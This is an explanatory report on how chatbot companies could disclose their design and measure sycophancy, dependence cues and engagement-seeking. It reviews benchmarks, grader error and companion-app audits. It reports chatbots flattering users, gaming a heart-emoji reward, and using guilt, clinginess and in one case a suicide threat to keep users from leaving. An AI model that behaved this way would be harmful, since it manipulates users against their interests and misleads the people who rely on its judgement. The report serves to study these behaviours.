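# Disclosing How a Chatbot Behaves and Disclosing How It Was Designed

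## What can be disclosed about a chatbot

A consumer chatbot is a service, such as ChatGPT or Meta AI, that answers messages in ordinary language. It runs on a large language model, a program trained on a very large body of text to produce more text. People use chatbots for recipes and code, and also for company and advice about their health, marriages and work. More than 1.2 billion people use ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's October 2026 announcement *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries*.

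Chatbots sometimes flatter these users, encourage them to rely on the chatbot rather than on other people, or prolong a conversation that has already served its purpose. A company can be open about such behaviour in two ways. Behavioural disclosure means measuring how often the chatbot does these things and publishing the rates. Each rate measures a propensity, which is how often a chatbot tends to behave in a given way in a given kind of situation. Design disclosure means publishing how the company made the chatbot, meaning the objectives, reward signals, training data, written rules, system prompt and launch criteria. Several of these terms are easiest to explain by following a chatbot from raw text to launch.

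### How a chatbot comes to behave as it does

Development starts with pretraining, in which the model processes an enormous quantity of text and adjusts its internal numbers until it predicts well how a passage continues. The resulting base model can continue a love letter or a tax form but has no consistent manner. A company could publish where the text came from, what it filtered out, and how much of the remainder is fiction, forum talk or chat logs. This information would relate only loosely to flattery or dependence, since nobody could predict a chatbot's manner from a list of websites. Knox, Bradford and colleagues (2025), in *Harmful Traits of AI Companions*, hypothesize that jealous partners in fiction and online posts may be one source of possessive chatbots.

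Post-training turns the base model into an assistant. It usually starts with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate example answers. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says that people or existing models write the company's example answers. A company could publish its instructions to the writers, a sample of the answers, and the names of any models that wrote them. The names matter because a model that imitates a flattering model may learn to flatter too.

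The next stage is reinforcement learning. The model writes responses to a prompt, each response gets a score, called the reward signal, and training makes high-scoring kinds of response more likely and low-scoring kinds less likely. Many reward signals start from human comparisons. *Separating the Wheat from the Chaff* (2026) describes a method in which evaluators choose between responses to the same query, and developers use those choices to build a signal that favours what the evaluators preferred. Companies combine several signals. OpenAI lists whether answers are correct, helpful, safe, in line with its written rules and liked by users, and says the relative weight of each signal helps shape the final behaviour.

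Meta has published an example of such weighting. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a reward model, a second model that only produces scores, to predict whether a user of Meta AI would put a heart emoji on a response. They then trained three versions of a chatbot that differed only in the weight on predicted hearts, which was 0, 0.1 or 0.3. Helpfulness had a weight of 0.7 and safety 0.3 in all three. In a live test, the version with a weight of 0.1 on hearts drew 9.7% more of them than the version with a weight of 0, and the version with a weight of 0.3 drew 28% more. A company could disclose the same things about its own product: each signal, the data behind it, its weight, and the instructions to the human raters. Georgetown Law's (2025) list of measures against sycophancy also includes an audit of the training data for explicit or implicit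 rewards for agreement and flattery.

A chatbot's behavior also depends on its system prompt, the written instructions on tone, tools and limits that the company normally puts ahead of the conversation. Users often can't see these instructions. The prompt is plain text, so a company can change it in an evening, as OpenAI did in April 2025 to curb flattery by an updated GPT-4o before withdrawing the update. Publishing the prompt takes almost no effort, but a published copy goes out of date quickly unless the company dates each version.

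A chatbot's memory feature carries details from earlier conversations into later ones, so two people who type the same words may get different replies. OpenAI has seen memory worsen sycophancy in some cases but has no evidence that it does so broadly. A company could publish what the feature stores and how the chatbot behaves with memory on and off. Georgetown Law also wants to know whether a company designed the feature to raise engagement and subscription revenue or to improve accuracy and safety.

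Before launch, the company tests the model. In the spring of 2025, OpenAI routinely ran automated tests on fixed sets of prompts, hands-on trials by staff, safety evaluations, and A/B tests, in which a small share of users got the new model and the company looked at their ratings, preferences and patterns of use. A company could publish the test results, the thresholds that would have stopped the launch, and who approved it.

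A design disclosure that covered only training would omit how the company chose which model to release. Suppose a company trains five candidate models with no reward for long conversations, then releases the one users talk to longest. Its list of reward signals would be accurate, but readers would not learn from it that the company had selected for long conversations. Han and colleagues recommend a similar practice for hearts. Across ten versions of Meta's model, their reward model's scores had a correlation of 0.95 with the change in hearts from real users. They propose using the scores, alongside checks on helpfulness and safety, to block releases that would please users less.

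### From intention to effect

Several steps lie between what a company wants and what happens to a user. The company states an intention, for instance that the chatbot should be supportive without flattering anyone. Engineers turn the intention into training objectives, made up of the examples, signals and weights that shape the model. Training, the system prompt and memory together produce the chatbot's behaviour. That behaviour may leave the user better informed, lonelier or much the same.

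Companies most readily publish their intentions. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) is a model specification, a company's written statement of how its model should behave. In the October 2025 version, OpenAI forbids its models to pursue revenue or upselling as a goal. For example, if a user short of money asks about upgrading, the model should tell them that the free plan may be enough. OpenAI has since revised the text, most recently in August 2026 according to its *Model Release Notes* (2026). In *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), OpenAI describes the same rule as a commitment about its own intentions, namely to optimise responses for the user's benefit and not for revenue or "non-beneficial time-on-site".

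Someone who has read that commitment still does not know the training objective. OpenAI calls the specification "an interface, not an implementation" and leaves the training recipe out of it. A company cannot train directly on "the user's benefit", so it has to use something countable instead, and that substitute differs from the benefit it stands for. For example, users put hearts on about 0.1% of the messages from Meta's chatbot, mostly in personal writing, recommendations and conversations where people bond with the chatbot, and often as a warm way to say goodbye. A company that intends to satisfy its users and trains on hearts is training on a small, affectionate part of what they do.

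Knowing the training objective isn't enough to predict a chatbot's behaviour either. When Han and colleagues optimised a model too strongly for heart reactions, it began ending responses with lines such as "Bye! Sending Love!", which drew hearts but helped nobody. Nobody reading the weights would have guessed this. OpenAI gives several reasons why its own models depart from its specification. Training may lag behind the text, which the company tends to write up to three months ahead of the models. Training can also teach the wrong thing by accident, and it cannot cover every situation that arises in real use. A model may also give the right answers in training for unintended reasons, then behave differently in a new situation. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI acknowledged that even qualities it had designed for, such as being supportive, can have unintended side effects.

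Knowing how a chatbot behaves, in turn, does not establish how it affects users. The same gushing reply may amuse one user and encourage another to go ahead with a ruinous plan. Knox and colleagues count a person as harmed by an AI companion only if that person is worse off overall than with no companion or with a more responsibly designed one. A published rate of flattery includes neither comparison. They propose that causes such as commercial incentives give chatbots traits that lead to harms such as reduced autonomy, but they present every link as an untested hypothesis.

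Design disclosure covers the intention, the objective, the system prompt, and the rules for launch. Behavioural disclosure covers the behaviour, either as a test rate (the share of responses showing it on a fixed set of test prompts) or as a deployment rate (the share of real conversations showing it). Neither covers the effect on users, which requires studying them. Inferring the design from the behaviour is also difficult, because the same high rate of flattery could come from the example answers, a reward signal, one sentence in the system prompt, or memory.

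### Sycophancy, dependence cues and engagement-seeking

Sycophancy is agreeing with, praising or validating a user beyond what the facts or the user's interests warrant. Suppose a man writes that he stopped his blood-pressure tablets two weeks ago, feels fine, and suspects his doctor of overprescribing. The chatbot replies that he knows his own body best and that questioning authority takes courage. High blood pressure usually has no symptoms, so feeling fine is very weak evidence that his is under control. The reply makes him more confident but omits this fact.

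*When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy* (2026) sets out three conditions that must all hold for a response to count as sycophantic: the user gives a cue that invites agreement, the response moves towards the cue, and independent judgement suffers as a result. Had the chatbot sympathised with the man's irritation and then told him to ring the surgery, it would have met the first two conditions but not the third. The definition does not require a factual error, which matters for measurement because much flattery concerns poems, business plans and quarrels, which have no answer key. In *EUDAIMONIA*, a benchmark of chatbots' social behaviour, Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) count deference (going along with wrong or questionable claims) separately from flattery (unsolicited praise), so a company that follows them would publish two rates rather than one.

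A dependence cue is something a chatbot says that encourages a user to rely on it emotionally or to prefer it to other people. For example, a woman writes that her sister has not called since their argument, and the chatbot answers that it will always be there for her and would never leave her waiting as her sister does. Huang and colleagues have a nearly equivalent category, "human relationship replacement", but theirs also covers a chatbot that merely presents itself as able to comfort a user in distress. "I'm here for you" could count by itself under their definition, while a narrower one might also require the criticism of her sister. Two companies could publish very different rates for identical chatbots because of this choice alone.

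Engagement-seeking is behaviour that prolongs or multiplies conversations without helping users with what they came for. For example, a user asks how long to boil an egg, gets the answer, says thanks and mentions going to bed. The chatbot replies that almost everyone makes one mistake with eggs and asks whether the user would like to hear it. Follow-up questions can also be helpful, such as asking whether the egg is straight from the fridge. Anyone counting instances of engagement-seeking therefore has to judge what the user wanted, and some users want long conversations. Huang and colleagues treat their rules as defaults that an informed adult may override, for example by asking for role-play.

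The last two behaviours overlap, because a user who feels needed will come back. Interface design researchers already used the term "attention-capture dark patterns" for older, non-conversational features, such as infinite scroll, that maximise time spent or daily visits against a person's will. *The AI Genie Phenomenon and Three Types of AI Chatbot Addiction* (2026) applies this idea to chatbots. Some of these features lie outside the chatbot's replies. A product can also seek engagement through push notifications, which a test of replies alone will not detect. Huang and colleagues leave notifications and time limits out of their benchmark for this reason.

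### Why a business might want such behaviour

The commercial case is that subscribers who feel attached renew, and free users who stay longer see more advertisements. Some evidence links these behaviours to business figures. Han and colleagues found that a ten-percentage-point higher share of hearts in a new user's first-day feedback was associated with 8% higher odds that the user was still active in the second week. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) reports that a message expressing romantic interest, from either the user or the chatbot, predicted that the rest of the conversation would run more than twice as long. Many of the conversations it analyses came from very heavy users. Both findings are correlations, and may arise because people who are enjoying themselves both give hearts and return, and because people in love talk a lot.

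Advertising has made the question more pressing. In January 2026, OpenAI announced that it would test advertisements on ChatGPT's free and cheapest paid tiers. In *Our approach to advertising and expanding access to ChatGPT* (2026), it promised that advertisements would not influence answers and said that it does not optimise for time spent in ChatGPT. By the end of August, according to *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026), advertising was earning OpenAI revenue at a rate of $1 billion a year, alongside subscriptions, sales to businesses and fees from developers.

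None of this shows that a given company trains for flattery or long conversations. Companies also have reasons not to, since a user on a flat subscription costs more to serve the longer they chat, and a chatbot known for manipulation loses customers. Some developers have openly optimised for engagement, and Knox and colleagues cite the companion chatbot XiaoIce as an example. But they also cite research in which carefully curated judgements from professional raters encouraged sycophancy, even though no user's attention was at stake. A high rate of flattery is therefore weak evidence of a commercial motive, and a company's sincere promise about its motives doesn't give much reason to expect a low rate.

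### Three audiences

People want different things from a disclosure. A user, or a parent acting for a child, wants to know whether to trust a particular answer or product. The user with the boiled egg would like to know whether the offer of one more fact is for their benefit, and they can't learn that directly from a table of reward weights or an average over a billion people.

A regulator asks whether a company broke a rule, which might be a statute, a ban on deceptive claims or the company's own public promise. To check a promise not to optimise for time spent, an official would need the reward signals and the launch criteria, because a chatbot can hold people for hours even if nobody intended it to. If the rule instead limited what a chatbot may say to a distressed teenager, the official would need evidence of behaviour, and the company's aims would matter less. The questions that Georgetown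 Law drew up for policymakers and enforcers cover both design and behaviour. They include what percentage of the training data rewards agreement, flattery or emotional reinforcement, and what percentage of the tests before a release revealed problems with sycophancy.

A researcher who wants to know what caused a chatbot's behaviour needs information about both its design and its behaviour, and preferably a comparison in which only one thing changes. In Meta's experiment with hearts, the three chatbots differed only in the weight on predicted hearts, so Han and colleagues could attribute the bubblier tone of the heavily weighted versions to that weight. An outsider with only the finished product and a published rate of flattery could have measured the tone but would have had to guess its cause.

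## How to measure sycophancy, dependence cues and engagement-seeking

To produce a test rate, a tester defines the behaviour, writes prompts that give the chatbot a chance to show it, and chooses something to compare the chatbot with. The tester also decides whether each test is one message or a longer conversation, then collects the responses. People or an automated grader (a language model) judge whether each response shows the behaviour, and the test rate is the share of judged responses that were flagged. Because every step involves a choice, two careful testers can get very different figures for the same chatbot.

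### Defining the behaviour

Researchers have used the word "sycophancy" for quite different things. *What Counts as AI Sycophancy?* (Ye, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) reviews 70 papers and sorts the behaviours in them by whether the chatbot defers to the user's position (a claim or an opinion) or to the user as a person (their abilities or feelings), and by whether it does so explicitly or through framing, omission and tone. The table gives the number of papers that studied each kind. One paper can count in several cells.

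| | Claims that can be checked | Opinions and values | Abilities and character | Feelings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit | 44 | 30 | 12 | 11 |
| Implicit | 11 | 16 | 1 | 5 |

The largest cell includes chatbots that give up a correct answer because the user objects. These cases are the easiest to test because there is an answer key. The cell with a single paper includes chatbots that quietly lower their standards for a user who seems unsure of themselves. A company could therefore choose a well-known benchmark and report a low rate of sycophancy without measuring anything on the right-hand side of the table.

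Ye and colleagues then asked 106 researchers to rate 24 chatbot behaviours on a scale from −3 (highly non-sycophantic) to +3 (highly sycophantic). Of these experts, 94.3% agreed that sycophancy is a significant problem in current systems, but they agreed much less about what it is. The reliability of a single expert's ratings was .184, where 1 would mean that the experts' ratings matched exactly. The average over all 106 experts had a reliability of .960, because individual differences cancel out in a large group. If one rater has reliability r, the mean of k raters has reliability kr / (1 + (k − 1)r). By this formula, a company would need about 18 such experts to reach .80, so a definition written by one in-house specialist is an unreliable basis for a published rate.

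Experts gave similar scores to explicit and implicit deference towards a user's position (averages of 1.13 and 1.20), but for behaviour towards the user as a person, they gave explicit forms 1.15 and implicit forms only 0.14, close to neutral. Unwarranted praise scored 1.74. Most experts would therefore agree with a company that counts open flattery as sycophancy. A company that also counts softened criticism will publish a higher rate, and critics will object that it is counting politeness. Most of the respondents were academics and two thirds worked in the United States, so a panel of therapists or teachers might have scored these behaviours differently.

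OpenAI's model specification and Anthropic's constitution also don't clearly address implicit forms of sycophancy. According to Ye and colleagues, the specification treats sycophancy mainly as a failure to be an accurate source, and the constitution treats it mainly as a failure of character in someone the user trusts.

Researchers can also settle a definition by asking ordinary readers. For *The Social Sycophancy Scale*, Rehani, Oldemburgo de Mello and colleagues (2026) had 877 people read conversations between a user and a chatbot and rate the chatbot on a list of statements. They started with 30 statements and kept eight, which fell into three groups. Uncritical agreement covers supporting the user's viewpoint and failing to disagree or question assumptions. Obsequiousness covers excessive flattery, eagerness to please and trying to get into the user's good graces. Excitement covers enthusiasm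 about the conversation and the user. Chatbots instructed to flatter the user scored higher on all three than chatbots instructed to challenge the user, whether the raters were people or language models. This was a fairly easy test, because the two sets of conversations were written to be very different.

Readers also tended to see the more sycophantic chatbots as more empathetic, so a company could lower its sycophancy score by making its chatbot colder. The scale produces an average between 1 and 5, not a rate. A company that wants to say "9% of responses were sycophantic" has to choose a cut-off, and the percentage will depend on that choice.

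### Prompts and baselines

*ELEPHANT* is a benchmark (a fixed set of prompts with a scoring method) for cases that have no answer key. Cheng, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *ELEPHANT*, borrowed the sociologist Erving Goffman's idea of "face", the image of themselves that people want others to accept. They count a response as socially sycophantic if it protects the user's face in one of four ways:

- validation, where the chatbot affirms the user's feelings or perspective;
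- indirectness, where it hedges and avoids clear guidance;
- framing, where it accepts a doubtful premise without question;
- moral sycophancy, where it takes the user's side in a conflict whichever side the user is on.

The prompts come mostly from real people. They include 3,027 requests for advice, 2,000 posts from the Reddit forum "Am I the Asshole" where the community judged the writer to be at fault, and 3,777 statements that assume something unproven, such as "I think my partner doesn't care about me".

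A raw rate on such prompts means little, because kind and sensible people also validate each other. Cheng and colleagues therefore score each dimension as the share of the model's responses that show the behaviour minus the share of human replies to the same prompts that show it. On the advice requests, the eleven models they tested validated the user in 72% of responses on average, compared with 22% of human replies, for a score of 50 percentage points. The models accepted the user's framing in 88% of responses on average, compared with 60% of human replies.

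The choice of baseline greatly affects the result. The human replies to the Reddit posts were top-voted comments on a forum known for bluntness, and Cheng and colleagues say these reflect Western, particularly American, norms. Compared with a tactful friend, the same chatbots would look less sycophantic. The statements with built-in assumptions had no human replies, so the researchers used a baseline of 50%. The models left the assumption unchallenged in 86% of cases, which gave a score of 36 points. With a baseline of zero, which they also report, the score would be 86.

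A chatbot that excuses a writer whom the Reddit forum condemned may be flattering the writer, or it may disagree with the forum about, say, who should pay for a wedding. To separate these explanations, Cheng and colleagues took 1,591 posts in which the forum sided with the writer and had a language model retell each story from the other party's point of view. A chatbot with consistent views should excuse only one of the two parties. The average model excused both in 48% of pairs, compared with the 25% expected if it had decided by coin toss. A chatbot that condemned everyone would get 0%, the best possible score, so a tester should also publish how often the chatbot blamed both sides.

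An older test of opinions needs the same care. A user describes their background and beliefs, then asks which of two positions the model supports. A model choosing at random would agree with the user about half the time. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) reports agreement rates of 91.7% to 93.5% for the finished versions of three small open models. These rates are far above chance, but a reader who compares them with 0% instead of 50% will overestimate the effect.

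### One message or a conversation

*SycEval* tests whether chatbots change their answers when a user objects. Fanous, Goldberg and colleagues (2025) asked ChatGPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro questions in mathematics and medicine, then contradicted the answers. The rebuttals grew in strength, from plain disagreement to a claim of expertise, an argument and finally a made-up citation. The paper calls a change from a correct answer to a wrong one regressive sycophancy, and the reverse progressive sycophancy. Across all three models, 58% of cases showed one or the other.

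Many people would call progressive sycophancy learning from a correction. In a survey by Ye and colleagues, experts gave their highest sycophancy rating to a change from a correct to an incorrect position. Ye and colleagues treated the opposite change as non-sycophantic in their analysis. A rate that combines the two penalises a model for accepting a valid objection.

*Why LLMs Give In* (2026), a study of false medical claims with 1.2 million trials, shows how the test format changes what counts as sycophancy. In the single-message version, the user includes a false claim in the question, and a response counts as sycophantic if it makes the same error as the claim. A model that didn't know the answer may be counted too. In some trials the researchers put the verified answer in the system prompt, which makes ignorance a less plausible explanation. In the longer version, the model first answers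 without seeing the claim, and the researchers keep only the trials in which that answer is correct. This removes the problem of ignorance, but two models are then tested on different questions, because a weak model answers fewer correctly at first, probably the ones it finds easiest.

Short tests may also miss behaviour that builds up. Ye and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that Claude's sycophancy rate was 18% in real conversations where users pushed back and 9% where they did not.

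### Grading and the margin of error

People can judge a few hundred responses, but most benchmarks need tens of thousands of judgements and so rely on automated graders. For *ELEPHANT*, Cheng and colleagues gave GPT-4o written instructions for each dimension and had it answer yes or no for every response. On 450 examples, the grader agreed with the majority verdict of three expert annotators at least 83% of the time on each dimension. That is respectable, but it means up to one verdict in six was wrong.

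Internal consistency is weaker evidence of a grader's accuracy than agreement with people. In *Sycophancy Through a Five-Level AI Response Validation Framework* (2026), four language models graded responses on six items, and the internal consistency of the ratings was above 0.99 out of a possible 1, meaning that a response with a high score on one item also scored high on the other five. A grader that mistook every polite response for a sycophantic one would be just as consistent.

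A worked example shows how much these errors matter. Suppose a company writes 400 prompts like the message from the man who stopped taking his blood-pressure tablets, collects one response to each, and its grader flags 36 as sycophantic. The test rate is 36/400, or 9%. Another 400 prompts of the same kind would give a slightly different number, and a confidence interval expresses that uncertainty. The Wilson interval is a good choice for low rates. With p for the observed rate, n for the number of responses and z = 1.96 for 95% confidence, it runs from centre − half-width to centre + half-width, where

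centre = (p + z²/2n) / (1 + z²/n)

half-width = z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²) / (1 + z²/n)

The interval is centred on 9.4%, plus or minus 2.8 points, so it runs from 6.6% to 12.2%. If a competitor's chatbot had 48 flagged responses out of 400, or 12%, the difference could easily be due to chance.

The interval assumes that the responses are independent. If the company had instead sent 100 prompts four times each, its 400 responses would cover only 100 situations, and the true uncertainty would be larger. The calculation would then have to treat the responses to each prompt as a group.

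The interval also takes every verdict of the grader as correct. Suppose that a check against human judgements shows that the grader catches 80% of truly sycophantic responses and wrongly flags 5% of the others. If the true rate is r, the grader will flag 0.80r + 0.05(1 − r) of all responses. Setting this equal to 0.09 and solving for r gives

r = (0.09 − 0.05) / (0.80 − 0.05) = 0.04 / 0.75 ≈ 5.3%

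So the corrected rate is not much more than half the published one. Of the 400 responses, about 21 were sycophantic. The grader caught 17 of those but also flagged about 19 harmless responses. When a behaviour is rare, even a low false-alarm rate can produce more false alarms than there are real cases. Applying the same correction to the ends of the interval changes it from 6.6%–12.2% to roughly 2.1%–9.6%.

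Even that is too optimistic, because the 5% is an estimate. If the grader wrongly flagged one of 20 harmless responses, the Wilson interval for its false-alarm rate would run from about 1% to 24%. A false-alarm rate of 9%, which is within that interval, would reduce the corrected rate to zero. Fanous and colleagues checked their grader against only 20 human labels for each of their two sets of questions. A company that wants to publish a rate below 10% needs several hundred labelled responses to support it.

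### Why Gemini came first on one benchmark and last on another

Gemini was the most sycophantic model on *SycEval* and the least sycophantic on *ELEPHANT*. Ye and colleagues attribute the reversal to subject matter. *SycEval* tests whether a model explicitly gives in to the user on checkable claims, while *ELEPHANT* covers advice, feelings and personal conflicts. A company can train a model to stand firm on arithmetic without making it less sycophantic about a family quarrel.

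That explanation is reasonable, but the figures also support a simpler one. On *SycEval*, Gemini had the highest overall rate of the three models (62.5%) but the lowest rate of regressive sycophancy (9.3%). It ranked first overall because it so often changed wrong answers to right ones. Counting only the harmful changes would put Gemini last on both benchmarks and mostly remove the contradiction. Also, Fanous and colleagues tested Gemini 1.5 Pro, while Cheng and colleagues tested the smaller Gemini 1.5 Flash.

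Gemini was not the least sycophantic model on every part of *ELEPHANT*. On the Reddit posts, it validated the writer about as often as human commenters did and accepted the writer's framing 21 points less often. On ordinary requests for advice, it validated users 52 points more often than people did, slightly above the average model. Cheng and colleagues point to similar conflicts with other tests. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had a low rate of sycophancy on DarkBench, a benchmark of manipulative chatbot behaviour that also has a category for retaining users, while the later Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a high rate on *ELEPHANT*.

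All these models are now old, and their scores are useful mainly for learning how to read benchmarks. Yang and colleagues avoided the problem of mismatched models by running three benchmarks on the same three models. The finished version of OLMo 3, a small model whose training data and methods are public, scored 67.9% on regressive sycophancy in *SycEval*, 93.5% on the opinion test and 86.8% on *ELEPHANT*. None of these scores is OLMo 3's overall sycophancy rate, but the benchmarks did not contradict each other about the order of the models. OLMo 3 scored highest on two of them and tied for highest on the other.

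For models in wide use in 2026, the most informative comparison comes from Klem and Peters (2026), in *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models*. They gave prompts from *ELEPHANT* to ChatGPT-5.3, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash and DeepSeek-V4-Flash through both the API and the ordinary website. Software developers use the API to send text to a model. On the website, the company adds its own system prompt and other features. Researchers nearly always use the API because it is cheap and easy to control. Klem and Peters cite a review which found that 96% of 113 sycophancy studies used it.

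| | API | Consumer website |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 45.4% | 63.8% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 47.1% | 57.4% |
| ChatGPT-5.3 | 63.6% | 81.6% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 68.3% | 60.5% |

These figures pool all four kinds of social sycophancy, which is crude, but they show how much the ranking depends on whether the models are tested through the API or the website. Claude had the lowest rate through the API and the second highest on the website. Some differences for individual kinds of sycophancy were larger. ChatGPT accepted the user's framing 30 percentage points more often on its website than through the API, and Claude was indirect 31 points more often. DeepSeek showed less moral sycophancy on its website, where it excused both sides of a conflict in 43% of pairs, compared with 82% through the API. Klem and Peters could not tell which feature of the websites was responsible. The companies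 could find out by switching the features off one at a time.

They also sent each prompt to the websites three times. For validation, indirectness and framing, the grader's three verdicts were identical in only 76% of cases. But the overall rates changed little, and the statistical conclusions were the same in all three runs for 15 of 16 comparisons. A rate over a thousand prompts is thus fairly stable, but a single response, such as a screenshot of an absurd compliment, is poor evidence about a chatbot.

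Claude Sonnet 4.6 was also consistently the least sycophantic model in *Sycophancy Through a Five-Level AI Response Validation Framework*, while Grok 4.20, DeepSeek V4 and Qwen 3.6 Plus had moderate to high scores. Personal conflicts tended to draw more sycophancy than conflicts at work, so a company could lower its model's average score by including more questions about work conflicts.

### Measuring attempts to keep the user

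Tests for dependence cues and engagement-seeking need a situation in which the chatbot might try to keep the user from leaving. De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, used the moment when the user says goodbye. They tested six companion apps, which offer users a chatbot friend or partner. GPT-4o played the user and exchanged four pairs of messages with the chatbot. The researchers then sent a farewell such as "I think I'll log off now" and recorded the reply. They did this 200 times for each app.

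Two of the researchers read the replies and sorted the manipulative ones into six tactics. The most common was to suggest that the user was leaving too soon (34% of manipulative replies). Others implied that the user was abandoning the chatbot (21%), pressed the user to answer a question (20%), hinted at something the user would miss (16%), described physically holding the user back (13%), or ignored the farewell (3%). Some of these replies, such as "I exist solely for you", are dependence cues as well as engagement-seeking.

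The share of manipulative replies was 59% for PolyBuzz, 57% for Talkie, 31% for Replika, 26.5% for Character.ai and 13.5% for Chai. Flourish, a wellness app run by a public benefit corporation, had none in 200 replies. The Wilson interval for that result is 0% to 1.9%, so Flourish may still give manipulative replies occasionally.

The five apps other than Flourish used such tactics in 374 of 1,000 replies to farewells, or 37.4%. The study describes this as 37% of 1,200 farewells, but that total includes Flourish, and the rate across all six apps is 31%. Neither percentage is a share of all conversations, because many people leave without saying goodbye. De Freitas and colleagues had earlier examined real conversations and found farewells in 11.5% of those on Flourish and 23.2% of those on Cleverbot, an older chatbot. If farewells were as rare on the five apps as on Flourish, and the apps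 answered them with these tactics at the same 37.4% rate, the tactics would appear in about 4% of conversations.

The audit shows what the apps do, but not whether anyone trained them to do it. De Freitas and colleagues see the contrast with Flourish as support for the idea that a company's aims matter, but Flourish differs from the other apps in many ways. On PolyBuzz, Talkie and Character.ai, the researchers picked popular characters, and Character.ai advertises that users create its characters. A clingy reply could come from a user's description of a jealous boyfriend rather than from training.

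Testing how a chatbot responds to a farewell also captures only one way it may try to keep a user. For *Breaking Up is Hard to Do*, Chen and Hiniker (2026) interviewed 16 young adults who were or had been in a romantic relationship with an AI companion, 13 of whom also shared excerpts from their chats. The companions escalated the relationship, claimed to need care and coaxed users into talking further. One threatened suicide when its user suggested ending the relationship. Interviews with 16 volunteers can't establish how common these behaviors are, but they can help testers choose which situations to include, such as a user proposing a breakup, which a benchmark made up only of people logging off for the night would miss.

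Whether a measure counts messages or conversations matters at least as much as the situation. *From Reliance to Overreliance* (Nguyen, Li and colleagues, 2026) examined 114 conversations donated by users of Replika and Character.AI for signs that the users relied too heavily on the chatbot. At least one sign appeared in 63.2% of the conversations but in only 9.8% of the users' messages. Visible harm to a user's wellbeing or relationships appeared in 10.5% of the conversations. If one message in ten shows a behaviour and the messages are independent, a conversation with ten messages has a 65% chance of containing it at least once. The study counted what users did, so none of its figures is a rate for the chatbot, but a company that counts dependence cues must also choose between counting messages and counting conversations.

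For a general-purpose chatbot, a tester could adapt the farewell method to ordinary tasks. In the boiled egg example, the grader would judge whether the reply to the user's thanks lets the conversation end, offers something useful, or hints at another fact to keep the user talking. As with sycophancy, comparing the chatbot's replies with human replies to the same messages would help, since shop assistants and friends also say "one more thing".

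### Evidence that the behaviour affects people

De Freitas and colleagues then tested whether the farewell tactics keep people chatting. In one experiment, 1,161 people chatted with an AI companion for 15 minutes, said goodbye and received a randomly assigned reply. After a neutral farewell, people stayed for 16 seconds on average and sent 0.23 further messages. After "before you go, I want to say one more thing", they stayed for 98 seconds and sent 3.6. Even after the least effective tactic, a plea not to leave, they stayed for 42 seconds.

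In a statistical analysis, the researchers linked the extra messages to curiosity and anger but found no sign that people stayed because they enjoyed it. They also read 250 of the conversations in which people wrote back after a manipulative reply, and in 75% of these the person said again that they were leaving. Many were just being polite. A company that took these longer conversations as proof of satisfied users would be mistaken.

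The best evidence on sycophancy comes from *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025), a preprint of a paper that *Science* published in 2026. It shares several authors with *ELEPHANT*. The researchers first measured how often eleven models endorsed what a user had done. On Reddit posts where the forum had blamed the writer, the models said the writer was not at fault in 51% of cases. The researchers then ran two experiments with a total of 1,604 people. In one, people read a response to an invented dilemma. In the other, 800 people discussed a real conflict of their own with a chatbot for eight rounds. Some used a sycophantic chatbot, which endorsed users' actions about as often as commercial models do, and others used a non-sycophantic one.

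After the live conversations, people who had talked to the sycophantic chatbot rated themselves as more in the right, by about one point on a seven-point scale. They were also less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship, by half a point. Yet they rated its responses 9% better, trusted it more and were more inclined to use it again. These results give testers good reason to measure sycophancy, and to use something other than user ratings to do it.

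The experiments compared one chatbot with another, so they cannot establish whether people would have been better off with no chatbot. They also recorded people's intentions immediately after the conversation, not whether people later acted on them. Because each participant used either a very agreeable chatbot or one built to avoid endorsing them, nobody can calculate from the results how much people would benefit if a published rate fell from 9% to 6%.

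### What a published rate must state

A company that wants others to be able to compare its rate should publish the following along with it:

- the definition, with the grader's full instructions and a few examples of responses just above and just below the line;
- the prompts, or a random sample of them, with an account of where they came from and how many concern each kind of situation;
- the exact model, the date, and whether the tester used the API or the consumer product, with the system prompt and memory settings;
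- the number of turns, who played the user, and how many times the tester sent each prompt;
- the unit of counting (response, message, pair or conversation), with the raw counts as well as the percentage;
- the baseline and the raw rate before subtracting it;
- the identity of the grader, its rates of missed cases and false alarms, and the number of human labels behind those rates;
- the confidence interval, and whether it allows for repeated prompts and for the grader's errors.

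The raw counts should show how many responses the tester left out. In the preprint on prosocial intentions, the rate of endorsement for general advice covers only responses that clearly affirmed or clearly rejected what the user had done. For a typical model, that left 885 of 3,027. Klem and Peters had to exclude only 16 of 19,000 pairs of verdicts. Either is acceptable, but readers need to know whether a percentage covers nearly all the responses or only some of them.

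The invented company with 36 flagged responses could write an adequate statement in a short paragraph. It might say that on 3 November the company sent 400 single messages, each containing a false belief about health, to the free version of its app with memory off, and collected one reply to each. The grader flagged 36 replies as endorsing the belief, or 9% (95% interval 6.6% to 12.2%). On 600 replies labelled by nurses, the grader correctly flagged 80% of true cases and wrongly flagged 5% of the others, so the corrected rate is about 5.3%.

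A second company could publish an equally careful paragraph and its results might still not be comparable, because its prompts might be easier or its grader more lenient. The two companies would need to use the same prompts and run both graders on the same set of human-labelled responses. A company that changes its own grader between releases should score the old model's responses again with the new grader and publish both figures.

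## How to report rates from real conversations

A deployment rate is measured in real conversations, so it reflects what people ask and how their conversations develop. Outsiders can rarely check the company's count, though, because the conversations are private.

### From a conversation log to a rate

The company first decides which conversations are eligible. In June 2026, OpenAI published deployment rates for 20 kinds of unwanted behaviour. The rates, which Williams, Sheahan and colleagues calculated in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, exclude temporary chats, enterprise accounts, conversations with attached files and all users who had not allowed OpenAI to use their data to improve its models. These exclusions are reasonable, but people may choose a temporary chat because the subject is sensitive.

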